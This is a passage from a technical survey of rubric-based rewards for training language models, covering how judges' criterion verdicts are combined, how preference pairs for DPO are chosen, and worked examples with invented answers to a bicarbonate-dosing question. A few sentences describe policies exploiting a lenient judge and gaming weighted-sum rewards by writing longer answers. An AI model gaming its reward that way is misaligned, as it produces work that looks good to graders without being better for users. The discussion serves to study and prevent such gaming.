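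The small probe also worked as a reward. It raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on RaR-Science from 0.232 to 0.643, with 2.3 hours of judging. Using written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter model took 25 hours of judging and produced a score of 0.594. The 8-billion-parameter probe did worst, at 0.506, despite being the most accurate on fixed answers. Xie and colleagues suspect that its scores bunched at the extremes and left GRPO too little variation to learn from. GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies, so part of the gain may come from fitting to how GPT-4o grades. In a blind check, though, the researchers preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases.

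Size is a poor guide when choosing an untrained judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several with the majority verdict of three frontier models, using model-written rubrics. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the majority on about 90% of medical criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge in Gunjal's experiments, agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Qwen3-30B-A3B, though larger than GPT-OSS-20B, agreed on only 62% and 68%, mainly because it was too lenient. In 37% of its medical verdicts, it marked a criterion as met when the majority did not. Leniency is more worrying than strictness because the model being trained learns to exploit it.

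A check of the judge before training may not stay valid, either. In *Autorubric*, two judges graded reports from three research systems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.654 on the weakest system's reports and 0.398 on the strongest's. If better answers are generally harder to grade, a developer should test the judge again on answers from late in training.

### What a preference leaves out

Xie and colleagues point out that a preference between two answers collapses all the criteria into one comparison. It records which answer won but not why. Verdicts on separate criteria record what each answer got right. Four answers to the bicarbonate question form six pairs, so a full set of preferences contains at most six yes-or-no facts. The same four answers yield 28 verdicts. Software can derive all six preferences and the reasons for each from these verdicts, but it can't reconstruct the verdicts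 from the preferences. Judges that compare two answers are also known to favour one because of its position, and scoring each answer separately avoids this bias.

The extra information covers only what the rubric mentions. A doctor comparing two answers may notice a dangerous error that no criterion describes, and the doctor's preference will reflect it.

Combining the verdicts into a single score also loses much of the detail. Seven yes-or-no verdicts can form 128 patterns, but with the bicarbonate weights they add up to only 24 different totals.

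### Four ways to combine verdicts

Let $c_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be its weight. The normalised weighted sum is the rule used for the warfarin example:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also sets negative scores to 0. Gunjal and colleagues instead divide by the sum of all weights, which is safe because they gave even pitfalls positive weights.

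Mahmoud and colleagues use a signed version. It gives credit for each pitfall that an answer avoids and divides by the total size of all the weights, ignoring their signs:

$$R_{\text{signed}} = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k c_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|(1-c_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The two formulas are closer than they look. If the positive weights add up to $W_+$ and the sizes of the negative ones to $W_-$, then before any clipping

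$$R_{\text{signed}} = \frac{W_+ R_{\text{sum}} + W_-}{W_+ + W_-}$$

Both therefore rank answers to a given prompt identically. They also give identical GRPO advantages, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the difference.

Clipping breaks this equivalence. The reply that recommends the full 780 mEq scores −2 points under the rewritten pitfall, which has a weight of −10. The clipped sum gives it 0, the same as a blank reply. The signed formula gives it 8/32, or 0.25, and the blank reply 10/32, or 0.31, so the policy can still learn that the dangerous reply is worse. Large pitfall weights also shrink the gaps between scores under the signed formula. With this rubric, a gap between two answers is only 69% as wide as under the unclipped sum, so the minimum margin for DPO pairs has to be set for the formula being used.

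The third method does without arithmetic. The judge reads the prompt $x$, the answer $y$ and the text of all the criteria, $d_1, \dots, d_K$, with labels such as "essential", and returns one overall mark:

$$R_{\text{overall}} = f_\phi(x, y, \{d_1, \dots, d_K\})$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the judge. Gunjal and colleagues told their judge to consider the criteria "holistically" and mark each answer from 1 to 10, then rescaled the mark to lie between 0 and 1. The judge can treat a fatal error as fatal without a weight that makes it so, but nobody can check how it weighed the criteria against each other.

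ReVeR's score is lexicographic: it ranks answers first by mandatory requirements and uses everything else only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by first letter before looking at the second. Liu and Wang divide the criteria into hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score a whole number from 0 to 100. If an answer meets $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its score is

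$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Dividing by 101 rather than 100 keeps the second term below 1, so perfect marks on every principle can't make up for one failed hard rule.

### Four answers to the bicarbonate question

The following four answers are invented. Each is scored with the signed formula and the original weights, whose sizes add up to 23.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
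| Formula (essential) | 5 | met | met | – | met |
| Safe dose (essential) | 5 | met | – | met | met |
| Reason for partial correction | 4 | met | – | met | met |
| Calculation steps | 3 | met | met | – | – |
| Patient data | 3 | met | met | met | – |
| Base deficit | 2 | – | met | met | – |
| Overcorrection (pitfall) | −1 | avoided | triggered | avoided | avoided |
| **Signed score** | | **21/23 = 0.91** | **13/23 = 0.57** | **15/23 = 0.65** | **15/23 = 0.65** |

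Answer A is nearly complete. B works carefully through the calculation, then recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. C gives the safe dose and explains it but never shows where the number comes from. D states the formula, the safe dose and the reason, and little else.

C and D tie at 15/23, although C fails one of the two essential criteria and D meets both. Nine patterns of verdicts produce that score, and in six of them the response fails one of the essentials.

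In the lexicographic score, the two essential criteria are hard rules and the other five are principles, with the pitfall reworded as an error to avoid. Each principle scores 100 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. D satisfies both hard rules and two of the five principles, so it averages 40 on the principles and scores 2 + 40/101, or 2.40. C satisfies one hard rule and four principles, so it scores 1 + 80/101, or 1.79. In a GRPO group of these four answers, D's advantage rises from −0.33 under the signed formula to +0.53, so training makes an answer like D more likely instead of less.

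The lexicographic score also has flaws. It counts hard rules without weighing them, so omitting the formula lowers the score as much as recommending five times the safe dose. B scores 1.59, below C, but only because C does better on the principles. If C had also left out the patient data and the base deficit, it would score 1.40 and rank below B. The doctor could make the safe dose the only hard rule, which would always put B last, but then C would outrank D. The remaining weights, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, no longer affect the score.

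### A sum or a single mark?

The judge decides the overall mark for these answers, so it can't be calculated in advance. Two experiments compare this method with a sum. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained on the overall mark did best in their main tests, which used model-written rubrics. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but brittle.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company NAVER, compared the weighted sum with the overall mark by training a medical model with each, using rubrics written by another model, Kimi-K3. After 200 steps, the model trained with the weighted sum scored higher on HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the benchmark, by 56.2 to 50.5, but its answers had grown about twice as long. After a correction for length, it scored 3.8 and the model trained with the overall mark scored 31.9. The order also reversed on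 HealthBench Professional, where the weighted sum led by 68.3 to 64.1 before the correction and trailed by 44.6 to 53.5 after it.

The report suggests that a judge stops raising its overall mark once an answer is good enough, while a sum rises with every further positive criterion met. The answers met 89.6% of positive criteria with the sum and 72.9% with the overall mark, which fits this explanation. The developers chose the overall mark for this stage. A developer who prefers a sum, perhaps because the experts want their weights applied, should at least monitor answer length.

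### Making essential criteria count

C and D tie because a sum lets easy points make up for missing essential ones. The strictest fix is to multiply the verdicts, so that an answer scores 1 only if it passes every check. Even answer A would then score 0. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) explains that this method expresses complete success directly but treats all partial successes alike.

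*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) confines the strictness to essential criteria. It multiplies the weighted sum by a factor $m$:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = m \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the graded score on criterion $k$, between 0 and 1. The factor is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. A separate factor also sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder option, which groups criteria that must all hold and scores each group as one item. The table starts from the signed formula and applies both ideas to the invented answers.

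| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two essentials grouped as one 10-point item | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Zero if an essential criterion fails | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Lexicographic score | 2.79 | 1.59 | 1.79 | 2.40 |

All three alternatives put D above C. The zero rule also gives C the same score as the far more dangerous B. Under that rule, GRPO can't learn anything from a group in which every answer fails an essential criterion, because they all score zero. This might happen early in training. Grouping keeps the differences between answers and the experts' weights, so it is a sensible first method to try with an expert-written rubric.

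A sum also assumes that criteria contribute independently, a weakness that *ExecRubrics* (2026) identifies. In the bicarbonate rubric, the calculation steps make sense only if the formula is right, so a judge that credits them when the formula is wrong gives the answer points it hasn't earned. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a graph of such dependencies for each rubric, adjusts the judge's scores to respect them, and only then computes the weighted sum.

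### When the weights don't act as written

If a judge returns confidence values instead of yes or no, a criterion's weight alone no longer determines its influence. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for those that don't. Its effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$. Suppose the judge's scores are less confident on a 5-point criterion, with a gain of 0.4, than on a 3-point one, with a gain of 0.9. The effective weights are 2.0 and 2.7, so the criterion the expert ranked lower has more influence.

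Rescaling every criterion to have the same gain seems the obvious repair, but it made rankings worse. The share of groups in the correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with the Mistral judge, because dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's random errors. Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores instead. For each group of answers, their method finds a typical low score $c_-$ and a typical high score $c_+$, moves anything outside that range to the nearer end, and takes the usual weighted average:

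$$R_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k \min\{c_+, \max\{c_-, D_{ik}\}\}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Clipped scores ranked 77.2% of groups correctly. When used as the GRPO reward for writing, with model-written rubrics, they raised a policy's average score on a separate benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2 across three runs. Unclipped scores raised it to 45.8.

The same researchers found that PointRubric's official weights did no better overall than equal ones. This is weak evidence about the value of experts' weights, because the test defines the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, regardless of their importance, so correct weights could hardly improve the result.

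### Training on one kind of criterion at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, avoid a single total altogether. They sort criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. During each stage of training, the reward comes from only one class, $C_m$:

$$r_m = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k c_k}{\sum_{k \in C_m} w_k}$$

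If the accuracy class consisted of the bicarbonate formula, safe dose and calculation steps, C would score 5/13 in that stage and D would score 10/13. Background detail could no longer make up for the formula missing from C.

This is one of the few experiments with expert-written rubrics. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others, averaging the results over five runs. Alternating between classes scored higher than a fixed sum at every model size, with 0.576 versus 0.556 for the smallest model and 0.788 versus 0.762 for the largest.

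The explanation for these modest gains is less convincing than the gains. Lan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, averaging several classes reduces the variance of the reward, and they measured a variance of 0.10 for the total against 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. They argue that the smaller spread weakens the training signal, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a uniform reduction in spread. Training on one class at a time may instead help by preventing easy criteria from hiding failures on hard ones. The order of the classes also affected the results, so users of the method must choose a schedule instead of weights between classes. While the policy trains on completeness, the reward does not penalise a wrong dose.

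### Borrowing from exam theory

Yazdani and colleagues treat criteria like exam questions. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, adapts item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which says how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

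$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward for answer $i$ is the quality that best explains all its verdicts:

$$\hat z_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Big(c_{ij}\log P_j(z) + (1-c_{ij})\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma_z^2}\right]$$

Here an avoided pitfall counts as $c_{ij}=1$. The last term pulls extreme estimates towards zero, and $\sigma_z$ controls how strongly. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

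科技行者's *用IRT测验理论给AI打分* (2026) recounts the paper's example of a rubric with five equally weighted criteria. One answer meets the four easiest criteria and another meets the four hardest. A weighted sum gives both 0.80, while the new method gives them 1.00 and 1.61. This difference depends on the shape of the curve, because with the more common logistic curve, the ranking would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria met, which is another weighted sum.

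On four sets of rubrics, including the model-written RaR-Science, the method raised the average share of criteria met by a 4-billion-parameter policy to 75.1%, compared with 73.4% for a weighted sum. With two other policies, it scored 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum on one and 0.1 points higher on the other. Each result comes from a single training run, so the evidence that the method produces better policies is weak. However, the answers were 11% to 48% shorter, depending on the policy.

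A more basic objection for expert-written rubrics is that a criterion's difficulty doesn't measure its importance, and the formula doesn't use the experts' weights. If nearly every answer gives the safe dose, that criterion is easy, and an answer that misses it can still earn a high score by meeting several harder but unimportant ones. The model also assumes that every criterion becomes more likely to be met as a single underlying quality improves, which fails when a rubric asks for both brevity and detail.

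The method's clearer benefit is that it requires less judging. Between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so judging them did not help separate those answers when the verdicts were summed. Yazdani and colleagues use the predicted difficulties to pick the criteria likely to be most informative about the current answers, and update their estimates after each round of verdicts. With half the criteria judged, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on a weighted sum of the full rubric. Judging half the criteria also cut the time per training step by 24% to 29% on the medical and science sets, compared with judging all of them.

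## Building preference pairs for DPO from rubric scores

To use DPO, a developer has to turn the rubric scores into preference pairs. The developer samples several answers to each prompt from the policy, has the judge grade them, selects pairs by some rule, and trains the policy on those pairs. The choice of rule matters a lot because 32 answers to a prompt form 496 possible pairs, and most developers keep only a few.

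The answers should normally come from the policy itself. Yu and colleagues tried DPO on a public set of pairs that other researchers had built for a different model family, and training converged slowly. Training was more stable when they first taught the policy to imitate the chosen answers, which brought it closer to the data. If the pairs mix answers from several models, the policy may also simply learn which model's style tends to win. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which careless mixing raised the success rate of attacks on the trained model from 12% to 51%.

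### Three rules applied to four answers

The four invented answers to the bicarbonate question form six pairs. Answer A is nearly complete. B recommends the full 780 mEq. C gives the safe dose but not the formula, and D gives the formula, the safe dose and the reason but little else. The table shows the results of applying three selection rules to these pairs, using the original weights, whose absolute values add up to 23.

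| Pair (chosen over rejected) | Margin in total score | Largest lead on one criterion | Chosen meets both essentials, rejected fails one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 points (0.35) | 5, safe dose | yes |
| A over C | 6 points (0.26) | 5, formula | yes |
| A over D | 6 points (0.26) | 3, calculation steps or patient data | no |
| D over B | 2 points (0.09) | 5, safe dose | yes |
| C over B | 2 points (0.09) | 5, safe dose | no |
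| D over C | 0 | 5, formula | yes |

The pair A over B does well under all three rules. A over D has a decent margin, but both answers state the formula and the safe dose, so the pair would only teach the policy to show its arithmetic and mention the patient's data. In D over C, only D states the formula, which the doctor marked as essential, but the two answers have equal total scores. Xie and colleagues treat equal scores as a tie, and a rule based on the margin would discard the pair.

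The single-criterion rule selects D over C, but it isn't very selective here, because five of the six pairs have a 5-point lead on some criterion. It also doesn't always determine which response should be preferred. C leads B by 5 points on the safe dose, and B leads C by 5 points on the formula, so the rule would accept that pair in either direction. The rule works better when the judge gives graded scores on each criterion, as in the 2025 checklist method, which keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest single-criterion gap.

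The essentials rule matches the doctor's priorities best, but it can discard useful pairs. C fails an essential criterion, so the rule excludes the pair that prefers C to B, even though a doctor would care most about the difference between 150 and 780 mEq. If none of the sampled answers meets every essential criterion, the prompt produces no pairs. That will happen most often on hard prompts, where the policy most needs training.

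Liu and Wang use a simpler procedure for ReVeR. The policy writes eight answers, the judge scores each one twice, and they pair the best complete answer with the worst. Their lexicographic score already puts hard rules first, so it includes much of the essentials rule. They rescale the score to between 0 and 1 and keep the pair if the gap is more than 0.05.

With the two essentials as hard rules, D leads C by 0.20, so the pair would easily pass this filter. If two answers meet the same number of hard rules, they need to differ by about 15 points out of 100 on the principles to pass. If the chosen answer meets one more hard rule than the rejected one, the pair passes unless the rejected answer is about 86 points better on the principles.

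### What DPO discards

The DPO loss doesn't include the rubric score, so every pair starts at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever its margin. The gradient, which determines each update, also ignores the margin. Yu and colleagues write it as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\Big]$$

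where $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it sets the strength, and it starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair. With $\beta = 0.5$, that is 0.25. Once training has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times likelier and the rejected one 7.4 times less likely, the factor falls to 0.06. It depends on how far the policy has already separated the two answers, and never on how far apart the rubric placed them.

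The experts' weights still influence which pairs the rule selects. But Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) prove in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that if a fixed rule picks pairs by rank, changing a weight does not change the selection until two answers swap ranks.

Suppose the doctor gives the bicarbonate formula a weight of $w$ instead of 5. The totals are then $16 + w$ for A, $8 + w$ for B, 15 for C and $10 + w$ for D. For any $w$ below 7, A is best and B is worst, so a rule that pairs the best answer with the worst selects A over B. Experts who disagree about whether the formula deserves 4 points or 5 would therefore get the same pair. Above 7, C becomes the worst answer and the pair changes to A over C.

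### Margin filters and offsets

The usual remedy is to drop pairs with small margins. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on recognising text in images, explains that when two answers are almost equally good, the updates for the chosen and rejected answers become similar and can conflict. A small margin also makes it easier for a judge's error to reverse the label. D beats B by 2 points, and the criterion on the reason for partial correction is worth 4, so one wrong verdict on that criterion would make B the chosen answer.

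Researchers disagree about whether to drop pairs with very large margins too. *DharmaOCR* sets no upper limit, on the grounds that large margins are instructive and that $\beta$ limits the updates enough. Wang and colleagues set one because a very large margin often reflects something trivial, such as a reply in the wrong language. The best setting may depend on where the answers come from. If they all come from one competent policy, few will be gibberish, and a large margin is more likely to reflect a real difference in content.

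A filter still treats all the surviving pairs alike. DPO with an offset keeps some information about the margin by changing the loss. If $m$ is the margin and $\alpha$ a constant, a simple version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) - \alpha m\big)$$

The policy now has to separate the answers by more than $\alpha m$ before the loss falls below $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 5$, the starting loss is 1.90 for A over B, 0.93 for D over B, and the usual 0.69 for a pair with no margin. The first update also weights A over B about 1.4 times as heavily as D over B.

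The offset is reliable only if the judge's verdicts, the experts' weights and the scoring formula get the size of each margin right, whereas ordinary DPO needs them only to get the order right. Changing the formula also changes the offset. For example, the signed formula gives narrower gaps than the unclipped sum, so $\alpha$ would need to rise to compensate. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both kept the standard DPO loss in their main experiments and worked on the choice of pairs.

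### rDPO: five rules for choosing pairs

Yu and colleagues at Huawei published the most detailed test of such rules in April 2026. Their method, rDPO, trains a model to answer questions about images. Several frontier models each drafted a rubric for every question, and a further step merged the drafts. The models worked from human answers where a dataset had trustworthy ones. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and includes a reference fact and a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The full pool has 300,000 questions, which the researchers chose because four smaller models disagreed about the answers.

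The policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, wrote 32 answers per question. The judge graded each answer three times and the researchers took the median verdict on every criterion. The score was the plain weighted sum, with no division by the total. Five rules then selected the pairs:

1. The chosen answer must get full credit on the essential criteria, apart from at most one partial credit, and must not contain repetition loops or mixed languages.
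2. The rejected answer must fail at least one essential criterion, or get only partial credit on at least two.
3. The margin must reach a minimum, which was 5 points in the experiments on margins.
4. If more than four pairs remain for a question, only the four with the largest margins stay.
5. No answer may appear in more than two pairs.

On the bicarbonate answers, these rules select A over B and A over C. D over B and D over C pass the first two rules but fall short of the minimum margin. In rDPO, no weight exceeds 3, so answers that meet the 5-point minimum must differ on at least two criteria. The minimum therefore excludes pairs that differ only in one decisive fact, although training on them would teach that fact very clearly.

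The first experiment compared rubric-based pairs with pairs chosen by a coarser outcome signal, such as whether the final answer is correct. Training started from the same policy and used the same recipe in both cases.

| Training data | Science diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Multi-step reasoning (M3CoT) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.10 | 82.32 | 77.00 | 81.14 |
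| Outcome-based pairs | 78.53 | 75.48 | 73.45 | 75.82 |
| Rubric-based pairs | 85.95 | 83.02 | 79.11 | 82.69 |

Outcome-based pairs made the model worse on all three tests. One possible reason is that a model can misread a chart and still reach the right number, and an outcome filter would then label the faulty reasoning as chosen. A rubric with criteria for the intermediate facts could catch the misreading, but the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The 5.32-point loss from outcome-based pairs is much larger than the 1.55-point gain from rubric-based pairs, so the result is better evidence that bad pairs do harm than that rubric-based pairs help much.

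The second experiment used a wider range of questions and Huawei's own benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full rDPO | 61.01 |
| Random pairs above the minimum margin, instead of the largest margins | 60.76 |
| Smallest margins above the minimum | 59.96 |
| No limit on reusing an answer | 59.34 |
| One stage of training instead of three | 59.27 |
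| No essential-criteria rules (rules 1 and 2) | 58.36 |

The essentials rules mattered most. Taking the largest margins instead of random ones raised the score by only 0.25 points. The paper gives one figure per version and no error bars, so that gain could easily be noise. Taking the smallest margins lowered the score by about a point. A developer with little time should therefore get the essentials rules right before tuning the margin.

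The untrained model scored 59.48 on the same benchmark, slightly above three of these versions. That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of rDPO, which trained the model to give short answers. When the researchers told the untrained model to be concise, its score fell to 52.36. The full method made up for that drop and scored about a point and a half above the original 59.48.

Yu and colleagues got their best results with $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model than the 0.1 that both Wang and colleagues and Cieślak and Łubiński used. They also tried adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of chosen answers. It usually made results worse, but it helped with counting questions, where the policy often gave a total before it had counted.

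Much of the knowledge in these pairs came from the models that wrote the rubrics. On benchmarks of human preferences, rubrics raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge from 71.7% to 74.8%, about the same as GPT-5.4's. Experts could supply this knowledge instead by writing the rubrics, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that.

### When a pair differs in several ways

The preference for A over B reflects more than the safe dose, because the answers differ on four criteria. A does better on the dose, the reason for partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall, while B does better on one criterion by mentioning what the base deficit means. The four criteria are worth 12 points in total, and the dose accounts for only 5 of them.

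The base deficit is a particular problem because C mentions it too. In both pairs that rDPO's rules select, the rejected answer mentions the base deficit and the chosen answer, A, does not. DPO could therefore train the model to omit a remark that earns 2 points under the rubric, because the pairs don't record that A won despite the omission.

The judge's verdicts show how two answers differ on the rubric's criteria, but not whether the chosen answer is also longer, friendlier or full of bullet points. If chosen answers are usually longer, the policy can learn to write at length without learning the medical content.

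In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) pair the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one, using a general judging prompt instead of a rubric for each question. As a safeguard, they drop a pair if one answer has more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter is easy to apply, but it can also remove good pairs. If A runs to 200 words because it shows every step of the calculation, and D covers the essentials in 60, the filter would drop the pair even though the extra length partly earned A its points.

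### The attribution ratio

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, from November 2026, addresses the problem one criterion at a time. Wang and colleagues, at Tencent, choose a criterion and have a model write prompts where that criterion should matter. Several models then write 20 answers to each prompt. A judge gives every answer two scores from 1 to 10, one for how well it meets the criterion and one for overall quality, which it scores without seeing the criterion. Each score is the median of three attempts.

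The method first checks whether the criterion matters for the prompt. It splits the answers into those that score above 7 on the criterion and those that score below 7, with at least two in each group. The groups' average blind scores must differ by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion has little effect on quality, for instance because it is a rule about citing sources and the prompt asks for a poem.

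The second check looks at individual pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the difference between the two answers' scores on the criterion, and $\Delta_B$ the difference between their blind scores. The attribution ratio is

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

(The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A pair needs a ratio of at least 0.6. With invented scores, and the safe dose as the criterion, it works like this:

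| Pair | Scores on the criterion | Blind scores | $\Delta_A$ | $\Delta_B$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 and 1 | 9 and 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| A over a garbled reply that suggests 200 mEq | 8 and 6 | 9 and 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The blind judge finds the same gap in both pairs. In the first, the difference in dose is large enough to explain it. In the second, the doses are fairly close and most of the gap probably comes from the garbled writing, so the method drops the second pair.

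The chosen answer must also be better on both scores and have a blind score of at least 6. The blind gap must be between 1 and 5 points, and no answer may appear in more than two pairs. The method then ranks the remaining pairs by $\text{AR} \times \Delta_B$, which favours pairs whose gap is large and in line with the criterion.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the criterion caused the preference. The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps, and any pair with $\Delta_A \geq \Delta_B$ gets a ratio of 1. Response A could beat response B by 7 points on the dose while the blind judge preferred A only for its tidy layout, and the ratio would still be 1.

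One of the paper's examples shows the weakness, because a policy could learn from it to write longer lists. The criterion requires varied ways of saying "thank you for your help". The chosen answer offers about ten phrases, and the rejected one offers five near-duplicates. The chosen and rejected answers score 9 and 5 on the criterion, and the blind judge gives them 10 and 9, so the ratio is 1. But the chosen list is also about twice as long.

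The most direct way to isolate a criterion would be to change only the relevant fact in an answer, for instance by replacing 150 with 780 in answer A. But even for CLAIR, a method based on minimal edits, Wang and colleagues report only 43% overlap between the intended and actual differences. An edited answer is also no longer the policy's own output, although a small edit should keep it close.

The results are encouraging but modest. On HealthBench, training on about 2,000 pairs built from the model-written criteria in RaR-Medicine raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 41.5 to 45.3. Training on 35,000 human-labelled pairs gave a similar score, 45.2, though those pairs covered general topics rather than medicine. In law, 6,158 pairs built from criteria drawn from Chinese statutes raised the same model's score from 41.3 to 47.9 on a benchmark of legal practice. The statutes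 are among the few criteria in these experiments that people wrote, but they weren't written for grading and have no weights.

Removing the attribution ratio lowered the score from 35.0 to 31.3 on a test of instruction following, but only from 47.9 to 46.7 in law and from 45.3 to 44.6 on HealthBench. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the last two drops may be noise. Using random pairs in law lowered the score to 33.4, well below the untrained model, so labeling pairs correctly evidently mattered far more than isolating the criterion.

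The method also needs many judge calls. The medical data took 5.4 million, or about 2,700 for each pair kept. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, is cheap, so the whole medical pipeline cost an estimated \$1,600 to \$1,900. Both scores come from the same model, so the "blind" judge may share the other's biases. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with three other models on a sample of 50 pairs, the pairs with the highest ratios stayed the same.

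### Showing the criteria during training

DPO loses the reason for a preference, but a developer could try to restore it as text. In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the pairs and labels unchanged and, during DPO training, added the same rubric to the prompt for both the chosen and the rejected answer. The rubric appeared with every pair for the first tenth of training, then less and less often, and they tested the finished model without it. The rubric was one general list of eight qualities, such as valid reasoning and completeness, not a weighted rubric for each prompt.

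The rubric changed what the model learned, but not reliably for the better. On Tulu 3, a public set of preference pairs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 50.0 across seven benchmarks with the rubric and 48.2 with ordinary DPO. The model had averaged 51.6 before any DPO, so the rubric only made the drop smaller. For Mistral-7B the average stayed at 45.3, but the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 8 points. Scores for open-ended writing improved slightly for all the models tested.

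In a shorter trial, Chen and colleagues compared two criteria of nearly equal length. After training with a criterion about reasoning, the model solved 70.8% of a set of reasoning puzzles within four attempts, compared with 68.6% after training with one about clarity. The wording made some difference, but the reasoning criterion brought no gain over ordinary DPO, which also reached 70.8%. A developer who has a rubric for every prompt will probably get more from using it to choose better pairs.

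### A good selector can build poor training data

Cieślak and Łubiński found in October 2026 that rubric weights tuned so that the top-scoring answer is usually the best one can fail badly when used to build preference pairs. Their main task was a simulated engineering problem rather than a written rubric. In it, a language model proposes rocket-engine designs, and a design succeeds if it is feasible to make and meets a mass budget. A learned critic scores both properties, and a simulator provides the ground truth.

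The researchers combined the two scores as $w s_F + s_M$, where $s_F$ is the feasibility score, $s_M$ is the mass score and $w$ is the weight on feasibility. For each of 1,000 requirements, they took 16 designs and paired the top four with the bottom four, which gave 4,000 pairs for every scoring rule. Another rule, the hard gate, works like an essential criterion. It ranked any design that the critic considered infeasible below all the others and ordered the rest by mass. The researchers then trained the same small model three times on each set of pairs.

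| Rule for ranking designs | Chosen minus rejected: feasibility | Chosen better than rejected: mass | Success per design after training | Success with the best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, $w = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| Best selector, $w = 0.005$ | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Balanced, $w = 0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.770 |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 | 0.758 |

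The second column gives the difference in the share of feasible designs, and the third gives the reduction in mass error. In the last column, a common two-step rule picks one of 16 designs from the trained model.

With $w = 0.005$, the top-ranked design succeeded 23.8% of the time on a validation set, the best result of the 13 weights tested. With $w = 0.1$, it succeeded only 13.4% of the time, but this weight produced much better training data. Selection only requires ranking a good design first, while training pairs also need rejected designs whose failures the model can learn from. With $w = 0.005$, the chosen and rejected designs hardly differed in feasibility, so the model could learn little about feasibility from them.

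The bicarbonate answers show the same thing on a small scale. Any weight below 7 for the formula correctly ranks A first and B last. But a training set made up only of pairs like A over B would teach the model to give the safe dose, which B lacks, and not the formula, which both answers state. Adding the pair A over C would teach the formula too, since C lacks it.

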